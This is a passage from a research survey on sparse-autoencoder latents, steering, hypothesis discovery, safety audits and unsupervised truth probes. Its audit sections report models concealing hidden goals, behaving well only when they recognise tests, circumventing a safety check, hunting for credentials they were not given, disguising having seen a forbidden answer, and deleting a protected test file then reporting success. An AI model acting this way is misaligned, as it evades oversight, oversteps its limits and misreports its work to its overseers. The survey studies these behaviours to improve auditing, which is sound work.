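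One of these methods, *difference-in-means*, needs almost no training. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. Wu and colleagues steered with a direction by adding it to the activations while the model answered an unrelated instruction. A second language model then gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept gets 0. The average steering scores over all four layers were as follows.

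| | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

(LoRA trains a small set of added weights. Prompting means telling the model in words to include the concept, or asking a language model whether a text contains it.)

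Much of the poor detection score came from the latents' descriptions. Choosing latents using the training examples instead raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so there was often a good detector with a different description. But a classifier that only counted words did about as well (0.914), evidently because the texts contained many words that gave the concept away.

Choosing latents with labels did not improve steering, and the linear probe steered worse than the latents even though it was nearly the best detector. A direction that is good for detecting a concept can be bad for producing it. Suppose a concept has the direction $a=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and an unrelated, highly variable feature has the direction $b=(0,1)$. The best detector reads only the first coordinate, because $b$ adds noise to the second. But adding the detector's direction, $(1,0)=\sqrt2\,a-b$, to an activation also subtracts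 the unrelated feature. Detection and steering therefore test different things, and a low detection score is no reason to expect that a latent's direction will have no effect.

### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that earlier work steered with the wrong latents. They distinguish *input features*, which respond to particular text, from *output features*, which make the model produce particular words. Researchers usually choose a latent by looking at the text that activates it, which identifies input features. A latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 fired on the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school" over and over. A latent in a later layer promoted words for hair but fired on different words. Amplifying it produced a sensible sentence about a girl's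 messy hair.

One way to find output features is to amplify a latent while the model reads a neutral phrase ("In my experience,") and measure how likely the model becomes to produce one of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction most promotes. Computing this *output score* requires one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. Few latents had both a high output score and a strong match between the words they promote and the words they fire on.

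On AxBench's concepts for the larger Gemma model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score by 86% in one layer (from 0.293 to 0.546) and by 21% in another (from 0.387 to 0.470). LoRA had scored about 0.6 in both layers, and prompting had scored more than 1. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but that is relative to the scores in the original study. Their own scores without selection, 0.293 and 0.387, were already well above those, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable.

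Dropping a latent also drops its concept from the average, whereas the supervised scores are averaged over every concept. In a sample from all layers, a threshold ten times more lenient removed about 60% of the latents. So the comparison shows that some latents steer nearly as well as fine-tuning, but someone who needs to steer one particular concept may find that its latent was removed.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 autoencoders on three models and tested whether the more interpretable ones steered better. The rank correlation between average interpretability score and average steering score was 0.30, which means that in a random pair, the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was close to zero among latents selected by how much amplifying each one changed the model's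 confidence in its most likely next token.

Selecting latents this way also gave better steering than selecting them by output score, with scores 13% to 41% higher depending on the model. The paper reports the improvement as 52.52%, but that is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Some of the improvement may come from the procedure itself, which tries several groups of latents for each autoencoder and keeps the group that steers best.

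Better labels also improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They matched each latent with the tag that best fitted where it fired, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. Steering with these latents scored close to LoRA on several sites, though still below prompting. They also filtered the latents by output score, but skipping that step made only a modest difference. Latents with accurate labels thus tended to have the effect their labels suggest, which is evidence that the network uses them. However, the method starts from the latents and keeps the tags that fit, so the results are weak evidence of how many tags have a usable latent. It also needs labelled data, so it loses one of the main advantages of unsupervised learning.

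A concept's effect may also be divided among latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. It also reports that latents with directions close to a supervised probe's tend to steer about equally well. One would expect this if training had split one concept into several latents.

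Even latents that look the same can have different effects. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two latents that fire on the word "green" and promote words for green. Both come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained to predict what later layers compute. When the researchers asked the model the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect on the answer. The second latent was mostly connected to later latents for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

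They then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike latents, with only one in each group that affected the answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it averaged 0.457 when given only the passages that activate each latent. This is the usual way of labelling latents, and here it was hardly better than guessing. Adding a list of the later latents that each one connects to improved the score to 0.381. The researchers call the work preliminary, and the sample was small and chosen to be difficult.

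### Discovering concepts instead of acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues respond that the negative studies test whether a method can detect or produce a concept the researcher has already named. They concede that latents may be worse at detection, since a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and worse than prompting at producing a concept, since chatbots are trained to follow instructions. But a dictionary can suggest concepts that nobody has thought of, which a linear probe cannot do. The researcher can search its long list of candidates for those that predict some outcome.

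Their main evidence comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with texts and an outcome, such as headlines and how often people clicked on them. It trains an autoencoder on embeddings of the texts, picks the latents that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each one. Each description gives a hypothesis, such as that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. Researchers test each hypothesis without using the autoencoder, by having a language model mark which texts in a new set fit the description and checking whether those texts differ in outcome from the rest.

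Movva and colleagues applied the method to headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant on new data, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. Some of the hypotheses were absent from earlier detailed analyses of the same data. In tests where the outcome depended on a few chosen topics, the method also recovered those topics better than competing methods.

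They also proved a bound on how much a description can lose. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in average outcome between texts where a latent fires and texts where it doesn't, and $S(\hat Z)$ the same difference for texts that do or don't fit its description. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\Pr[Z=0])}.$$

Suppose a latent fires on 5% of headlines, and those headlines win 62% of their comparisons while the rest win 50%, so $S(Z)$ is 0.12. If the description has a precision and recall of 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.105, and the guaranteed difference for the description is only 0.015. If precision and recall are 0.8, the bound doesn't guarantee any difference. Descriptions may do much better than the bound in practice, but a hypothesis gets its credibility from the test on new data.

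That test also makes unreliable latents less harmful here. A latent that misses half the headlines about surprise would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest that surprise matters. A significant hypothesis may not identify a cause, though, because headlines that mention surprise may differ from others in other ways. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses part of this problem by accounting for other variables when it selects latents.

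Discovering concepts and using them can overlap. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used latents to find signs that a text was written by AI and then built strong classifiers from those signs. Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that better methods may make latents competitive for known concepts too.

The headline result is about texts and readers, so it doesn't matter whether the embedding model uses the latent for surprise, but this does matter when the hypothesis is about a network. Peng, Movva and colleagues give the example of a language model writing a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". Researchers found that latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model was already planning the second. Labeling more texts that mention rabbits could not have tested that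 idea, so the researchers had to intervene on the model.

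## Unsupervised features in safety audits

A developer may need to know whether a language model has a hidden goal, lies to its users, or behaves well only when it recognises a test. An auditor often can't say in advance what the problem will look like, so a method that suggests concepts without labels should be especially useful. Researchers have planted known problems in models for auditors to find, and they have also used latents to examine commercial models, where nobody knows beforehand what problems exist.

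### Finding a hidden goal

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). This result doesn't show which tools helped them find it, and people can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer.

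AI agents can audit the same model repeatedly because each run starts afresh. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent investigated a model with a hidden goal by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding the goal. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this.

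This is good evidence that looking inside a model can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. But it comes from one model, which Anthropic had also used while developing the agents, and an outside auditor usually wouldn't have the training data.

### A latent for toxic characters

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) uses latents to explain a side effect of training. After further training on insecure code, or on bad advice in a single field such as car maintenance, GPT-4o starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training examples don't explain why the change is so broad.

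The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary training text. They ran the original and the retrained models on 44 test questions and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose after retraining. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious answers. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, fired mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models' activations suppressed them. Several of the other nine latents responded to sarcasm.

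These results suggest that GPT-4o may have learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Training it on bad advice would then strengthen the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

The toxic persona latent was also more sensitive than the test questions. It became more active when only 5% of the new training examples were bad, while the models still gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions. Malicious answers appeared only at 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code. Each mixture produced a separate model, so this doesn't show that the models trained on 5% bad data would have misbehaved later. But the latent also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which had become more deceptive but still passed the main test.

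Simpler methods revealed some of what the autoencoders did. A language model could easily grade the answers as malicious, and some reasoning models wrote about adopting a "bad boy" persona before answering. Wang and colleagues say that autoencoders let them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions, but they are judging from their own experience.

They also tested whether they could have found these latents without the 44 questions. They ranked the latents again using only the new training data, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were all in the top 100. So an auditor could have found them by reading 100 descriptions instead of 2.1 million. The auditor would still have needed questions that bring out malicious answers to work out which of the 100 caused them.

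### Why it helps to have two versions of a model

Let $\bar z_j$ be latent $j$'s average activation on some set of texts before the extra training, and $\bar z'_j$ its average on the same texts afterwards. The ranking uses the difference,

$$\Delta_j=\bar z'_j-\bar z_j .$$

Suppose a latent for question marks has an average activation of 6 in both the original and retrained models, while one for toxic characters rises from 0.01 to 0.3. If an auditor ranked latents by their activation in the retrained model alone, the question-mark latent would score 20 times as high as the toxic one, and thousands of other harmless latents might also rank above it. Subtracting the original averages from the retrained ones gives scores of 0 for question marks and 0.29 for toxic characters. The auditor can therefore shorten the list before working out what any latent means. Comparing neurons before and after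 training has the same advantage.

The method can't find a problem that is equally strong in both versions of the model, because comparing them cancels it out. It also works best when little else has changed between the versions. Wang and colleagues point out that their extra training was brief and narrow, so the misbehaviour was probably one of the largest changes. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and how to trigger it.

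The full training of a commercial chatbot changes much more. When Anthropic compared an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final one on ordinary chat questions, the latents whose activation increased the most were mostly ones that tracked the format of the conversation. With a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic struggled to trace changes in misbehaviour to particular latents, partly because the effect of steering with the same latent often changed during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data found examples that had reinforced the misbehaviour.

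### Awareness of being tested

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the 2025 safety report for that model, tried to measure this effect by comparing the early and final versions on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. The latents whose activation rose most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional entities and machine-generated text. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

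They then suppressed ten latents, one at a time, that seemed related to tests or fiction. They did the same with four directions they had made without an autoencoder, by subtracting the activations for one short prompt from those for another. For one of these directions, one prompt was a statement that a scenario was fictional and the other was a statement that it was real.

On 100 tempting prompts, more than 80% of the unaltered model's responses stated that it was being tested, and none involved misconduct. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, at rates of up to 8% to 9%. Suppressing ten random latents reduced the remarks less and caused no misconduct, so the effect wasn't simply due to disturbing the model. In scenarios about financial crime, however, there was no misconduct even under suppression.

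The researchers may not have needed a dictionary. An auditor could have guessed that test awareness mattered by reading the model's answers, since most of them contained remarks about being tested. The directions made from pairs of prompts also had effects similar to those of the latents. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing either a latent for fake content or a direction for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

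Suppressing the latents also gives little evidence of how much they matter when nobody is intervening. To test this, Anthropic had the earlier version of the model answer each of the 100 prompts ten times. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the latents predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance.

In 2026, Anthropic studied Claude Opus 4.6 using latents and other tools, including the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated test awareness with a related tool, the *activation verbaliser*, and with a direction made from contrasting prompts. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed test awareness, mostly without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary coding sessions inside the company, about 0.3% of turns showed test awareness.

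Suppressing directions for test awareness again moderately increased misbehaviour. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that this result doesn't show how much of the awareness the researchers had removed. The model might behave even worse with none. Anthropic reports that test awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5 is also significant and not always stated.

### Monitoring a model during training

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview used latents differently, to pick out training records for review. Anthropic listed concepts, including deception, cheating and distress, and used contrasting examples to find latents for them. It then sampled records of the model's training and flagged those in which a latent's highest value was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged records and discarded those in which the latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, and people read the most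 concerning ones.

In one record, the model searched for files that would reveal how its work was scored, and a latent for strategic manipulation fired during the search. In another case, latents for secrecy and evasion fired while the model planned how to get around a safety check, although its text didn't mention concealment.

This method found real incidents, but people had to choose most of the concepts first. A threshold at the top 1% will flag about one in 100 ordinary records for each latent, whatever the latent represents. Published examples of detections can't show how many similar incidents the latents missed.

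The audits also don't show how much someone could have learned from the text alone. In one incident, the model came across an answer it was not supposed to see, and latents for avoiding suspicion fired as it disguised having seen it. But the model had also written that its estimate should look "tight but not implausibly tight", which would be enough to make a reader suspicious without the latents.

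In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) systematically compared AI agents with and without access to a model's activations. They collected unexpected behaviours, such as coding mistakes, and tested which prompt edits affected those behaviours. An agent then read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also inspect the model's activations with an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a related tool that describes activations in words. None of these agents predicted better than one that saw only the transcript.

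The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never a causal link between them. Most of the behaviours were simpler than those in system cards, so the tools might still help with cases of concealment. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until an intervention confirms them. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone.

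### Text about deception and acts of deception

A latent can respond to deception as a topic, so Anthropic had to discard records in which the model was only reading about a concept. A latent that tracks whether the model itself is deceiving someone should behave differently, as these four cases show.

| Text | Model's answer | Latent for the topic | Latent for the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story about a fraud | Accurate summary | Fires | Silent |
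| A story about a fraud | Deliberately false summary | Fires | Fires |
| A train timetable | Correct departure time | Silent | Silent |
| A train timetable | Deliberately false time | Silent | Fires |

If a latent fires most strongly on stories and news reports about liars, the label "deception" fits, but an auditor can't infer from the label whether the latent will fire when the model itself lies.

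To test whether a latent is involved in lying, a researcher can give a model the same prompt many times and compare the latent's activity when the model lies with its activity when the model tells the truth. The researcher must first check that the model gives the correct answer in a neutral setting, so that mistakes aren't counted as lies. If the latent fires only after the false statement, it may be a reaction to what the model has just written. If it fires earlier, the researcher can suppress it and see whether the model lies less often, suppressing random latents as a control.

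*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a few latents that were active almost exclusively under one type of instruction, either truthful or deceptive. Because the prompts differed in their instructions, the latents could have been responding to the instruction to deceive rather than to deception itself. They might not detect a model that lied on its own initiative, since that instruction would be absent.

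In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied lies that models told without being instructed to. They placed models in a game in which a player with a secret role could win by lying about it, and all 38 models lied at least once. In Gemma 2, latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies they examined, and only a latent for secrecy activated reliably.

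They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents related to deception, and none stopped it from lying. The same procedure could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so it worked for at least one topic. The study is preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models, and a bluff in a game may differ from lying to a user. Still, it shows that an auditor can't assume a latent labelled "deception" will fire when a model deceives.

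In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading. The latents, taken together and without their labels, separated cases in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. The latents that differed most between the two groups were for securities regulation, financial transactions, trading code and quantities in structured data. The separation may therefore reflect different kinds of prompt or answer rather than dishonesty.

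Training a classifier on all the latents avoids the problem of bad labels, but it requires examples of lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared classifiers trained on latents with classifiers trained on raw activations, using one layer of Gemma 2 27B. Those trained on latents generally did equally well or slightly worse across several kinds of deception. Using latents improved some of the classifiers in a setting where deception overlapped with other safety-related signals.

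Steering results can also be hard to interpret. In one incident, Claude Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that it had not been given. Steering a latent for unsafe code in either direction reduced this behavior. Increasing the latent made the model refuse to continue, while decreasing it made the model use ordinary methods. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents the unsafe action together with a sense that it is wrong, so a strong increase triggers a refusal. Testing only one direction would give a researcher a misleading idea of what the latent does.

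### Auditing tools compared on 56 models

A few case studies can't show which tools usually work, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

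An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools, which used a second language model to write many varied prompts, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

Autoencoders did help in one case, where the researchers had used documents to make a model oppose AI regulation and the weaker method to prevent it from confessing. The agent exposed the behaviour in one of 16 runs through conversation alone, and in eight with an autoencoder. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the prompt-writing tools.

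Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The autoencoder found a relevant latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent didn't follow up on it and asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A latent's description can identify a subject without identifying what the model does wrong there. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might have made better use of the latent.

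Latents were also hard for the agent to use because it saw which ones fired on 50 general prompts in the altered model, but not which fired in the original Llama. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent that compared activations before and after training identified the subject of the training data much better than agents that could only send prompts. Autoencoders might therefore still help an auditor who has both versions of the model, despite their poor result here.

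No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, where the researchers had planted the behaviour with example conversations and used the stronger method to prevent confessions.

Some failures may occur because the planted behaviour is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the benchmark's smaller models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. The main results above come from the Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did.

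### When no latent fires

An auditor who finds a suspicious latent can investigate further. It is much harder to know what to conclude when none appears. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a certain problem, and let $r$ be the probability that the latents would reveal it if it did. If there are no false alarms, the probability that the model has the problem after an audit finds nothing is

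$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)} .$$

If $p$ is 10%, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 1% when $r$ is 90%, but only to about 7% when $r$ is 30%. For problems that nobody has planted, $r$ is unknown.

Another incident from the training of Claude Mythos Preview shows why $r$ might be low. The model deleted a test file that it was told not to modify, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The activation verbaliser produced descriptions about grading on roughly 10% of the tokens. Anthropic found latents for rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader, and suspects that the dictionary was too small to learn one. Verbalisers can invent details, and the instructions had mentioned rewards, so the descriptions aren't conclusive. But if they were right, an auditor relying on the dictionary would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't considering how it would be graded.

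A concept's latent can also fail to fire because of absorption, or the concept can be spread over several latents with misleading labels. Even a perfect latent won't fire if the audit never includes a situation that activates the concept.

Auditors can estimate $r$ from planted behaviours, especially if they also examine models with nothing planted in them to measure false alarms. But these estimates may be too high for problems that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a natural problem might develop more diffusely. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods of studying a model's internals are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. No audit has yet shown that a missing latent means the model lacks the concept.

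## Searching for a model's knowledge without labels

A sparse autoencoder may have no latent for a concept that an auditor cares about, because its training objective doesn't refer to any particular concept. Another approach is to specify a property that the concept must have and search the model's activations for a direction with that property. Researchers have mostly tried this with truth. A model can repeat a common misconception even when its activations contain the right answer. For questions that people can't answer, nobody has the labels needed to train an ordinary probe.

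The best-known method is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It uses the fact that a clear yes-or-no question has exactly one correct answer.

### How contrast-consistent search works

The researcher first turns each question into a *contrast pair*, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher then runs the language model on both texts and records its activation at the last token of each.

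The two activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe could use this difference to classify every "Yes" text as true and every "No" text as false. To prevent that, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation.

The last step is to train a linear probe that turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. If it gives $p^+$ to the "Yes" text and $p^-$ to the "No" text, the loss for the pair is

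$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. It would be 0.25 if both probabilities were 0.5, and 1.13 if they were 0.9 and 0.8. The probe's answer is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, here 0.85, so it answers "yes". But a probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would have the same loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine which answer is true, so Burns and colleagues used the labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

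"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions, with six language models that are small by today's standards. The averages exclude one model that had trained on most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made half of the answers positive. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

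In one model, a prefix of wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%. This could mean that the model had knowledge its answers didn't reflect, or the unusual prompt may simply have disrupted the model's answers. Burns and colleagues noticed that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, which supports the second explanation.

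They also tried a simpler method that ignores consistency. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair varies most. This method scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS. They concluded that truth is often a prominent feature of the activations. The result also suggests that the consistency condition contributed little.

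### Any feature can satisfy the condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is not specific to truth. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Consider a probe with

$$p^+=h,\qquad p^-=1-h .$$

One of the two probabilities is always 1 and the other 0, so they add up to one and the smaller is zero. The loss is therefore zero, its lowest possible value. A further proof shows that for any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, another probe sorts them that way and has the same loss, using a slightly corrected form of the loss. The result resembles the general impossibility theorem for unsupervised learning of independent factors.

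The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can use only what the activations represent linearly, and they may not represent at all whether a question has an even or odd number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on features that a model would represent.

In the first, they took prompts asking Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about the sentiment of film reviews. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA now separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

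In the second, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe could get the same result by checking whether the answer at the end matched the word Alice had used, so the methods may not have detected an opinion as such.

In a third experiment, the prompt included examples of Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for new texts about companies, though PCA mostly gave the right one.

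The distraction didn't always work. On a task about the topics of texts, the right answer was more prominent than the random words, and PCA still found it. A model further trained to follow instructions was also more resistant, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect. So whether these methods find the truth depends on what else is in the data and how strongly the model represents it.

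### Why a search for consistency finds large features

CCS can learn "Banana" even though the word appears in both texts of a pair. A probe for it would seem to give both texts the same probability, which the loss penalises. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains how the normalisation step can lead CCS to learn it.

Suppose banana prompts have a value of 1.5 along some direction when they end in "positive" and −1.5 when they end in "negative", while shed prompts have 0.5 and −0.5. The average is then 1 for "positive" endings and −1 for "negative" endings. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for banana prompts, but −0.5 and 0.5 for shed prompts. The values in each pair are still opposite, but which one is positive now depends only on the random word. A probe along this direction can be as consistent and confident as one that detects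 the truth.

They also show why CCS and PCA tend to find the same thing. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the values of a pair's two texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathbb{E}[X^2]+\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which lets a probe be confident. The last term adds to the variance when the two values have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. Directions with high variance in the pair differences therefore tend to have a low CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

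So CCS tends to find large features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, although it doesn't reconstruct anything. But anything that is the same in both texts of a pair cancels out in CCS, however much of the total variance it accounts for, while an autoencoder has to reconstruct it. An autoencoder can also have separate latents for sentiment and the random word, whereas CCS returns a single direction. Both methods find features that are prominent under their own objectives, and neither objective is specific to truth.

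### Removing distractions

Laurito and colleagues proposed *Cluster-Norm*, which normalises different kinds of prompt separately. It averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out information about truth because one text is true and the other false. It then groups pairs with similar averages and normalises within each group. In the example above, the banana and shed prompts would form separate groups, and subtracting each group's averages would leave every activation at zero along the misleading direction.

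When random words were added to film reviews, the method raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of PCA from 0.51 to 0.81. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, CCS rose from 0.56 to 0.77, but PCA barely improved, from 0.68 to 0.69. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94 and 0.85 on the two tasks. The method removes some of the other prominent features, but CCS and PCA still find truth only if it is the most prominent feature that remains.

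Cluster-Norm also doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it is simulating. Accuracy still depended on the wording of the prompt, such as whether it included an instruction to interpret claims literally. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist even if researchers add more consistency conditions, because a character's beliefs can be consistent too.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

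A direct test requires a model that represents the right answer internally but outputs a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained 96 such models on tasks such as arithmetic. The models answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made systematic errors when "Bob" did. With "Bob", for example, a model would accept a sum whose first digit was one too high.

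The hardest test was to recover the right answers to difficult questions in Bob's prompts. A probe trained on Bob's own answers had an average AUC of 0.53 on this test, while a probe trained on correct answers reached 0.87 on Alice's difficult questions. CCS and PCA, trained only on Alice's easy questions, each recovered 54% of the gap between these two scores. Logistic regression on the same contrast pairs, with labels, recovered 75%. The models therefore represented the right answer in a way that carried over to prompts where they gave a wrong one.

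When the unsupervised methods were trained on all the prompts, including Bob's, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap and PCA 36%. Much of their earlier success came from using only cases in which the model gave true answers. Selecting those cases requires someone to know which they are, which is a form of supervision.

### Labels that predict one another

Instead of looking for a direction, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a set of labels that a model finds coherent. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), scores a set of labelled examples $D$ by

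$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is how well the model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.4, compared with about −2.8 if it can only guess and gives each a probability of 0.5.

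The search starts from a few random labels and adds or revises one at a time, fixing any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and some that lower it, though it keeps the latter less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of CCS probes and of models trained on human labels or on the correct labels.

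| Task | ICM | CCS | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |

The labels in the last row came from single human annotators, and those in the other rows were the correct ones. The comparison with CCS isn't entirely fair, because CCS trains only a linear probe, while ICM retrains the model. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic model scored its answers as highly on average as those of an assistant trained with human labels, though lower on maths and code.

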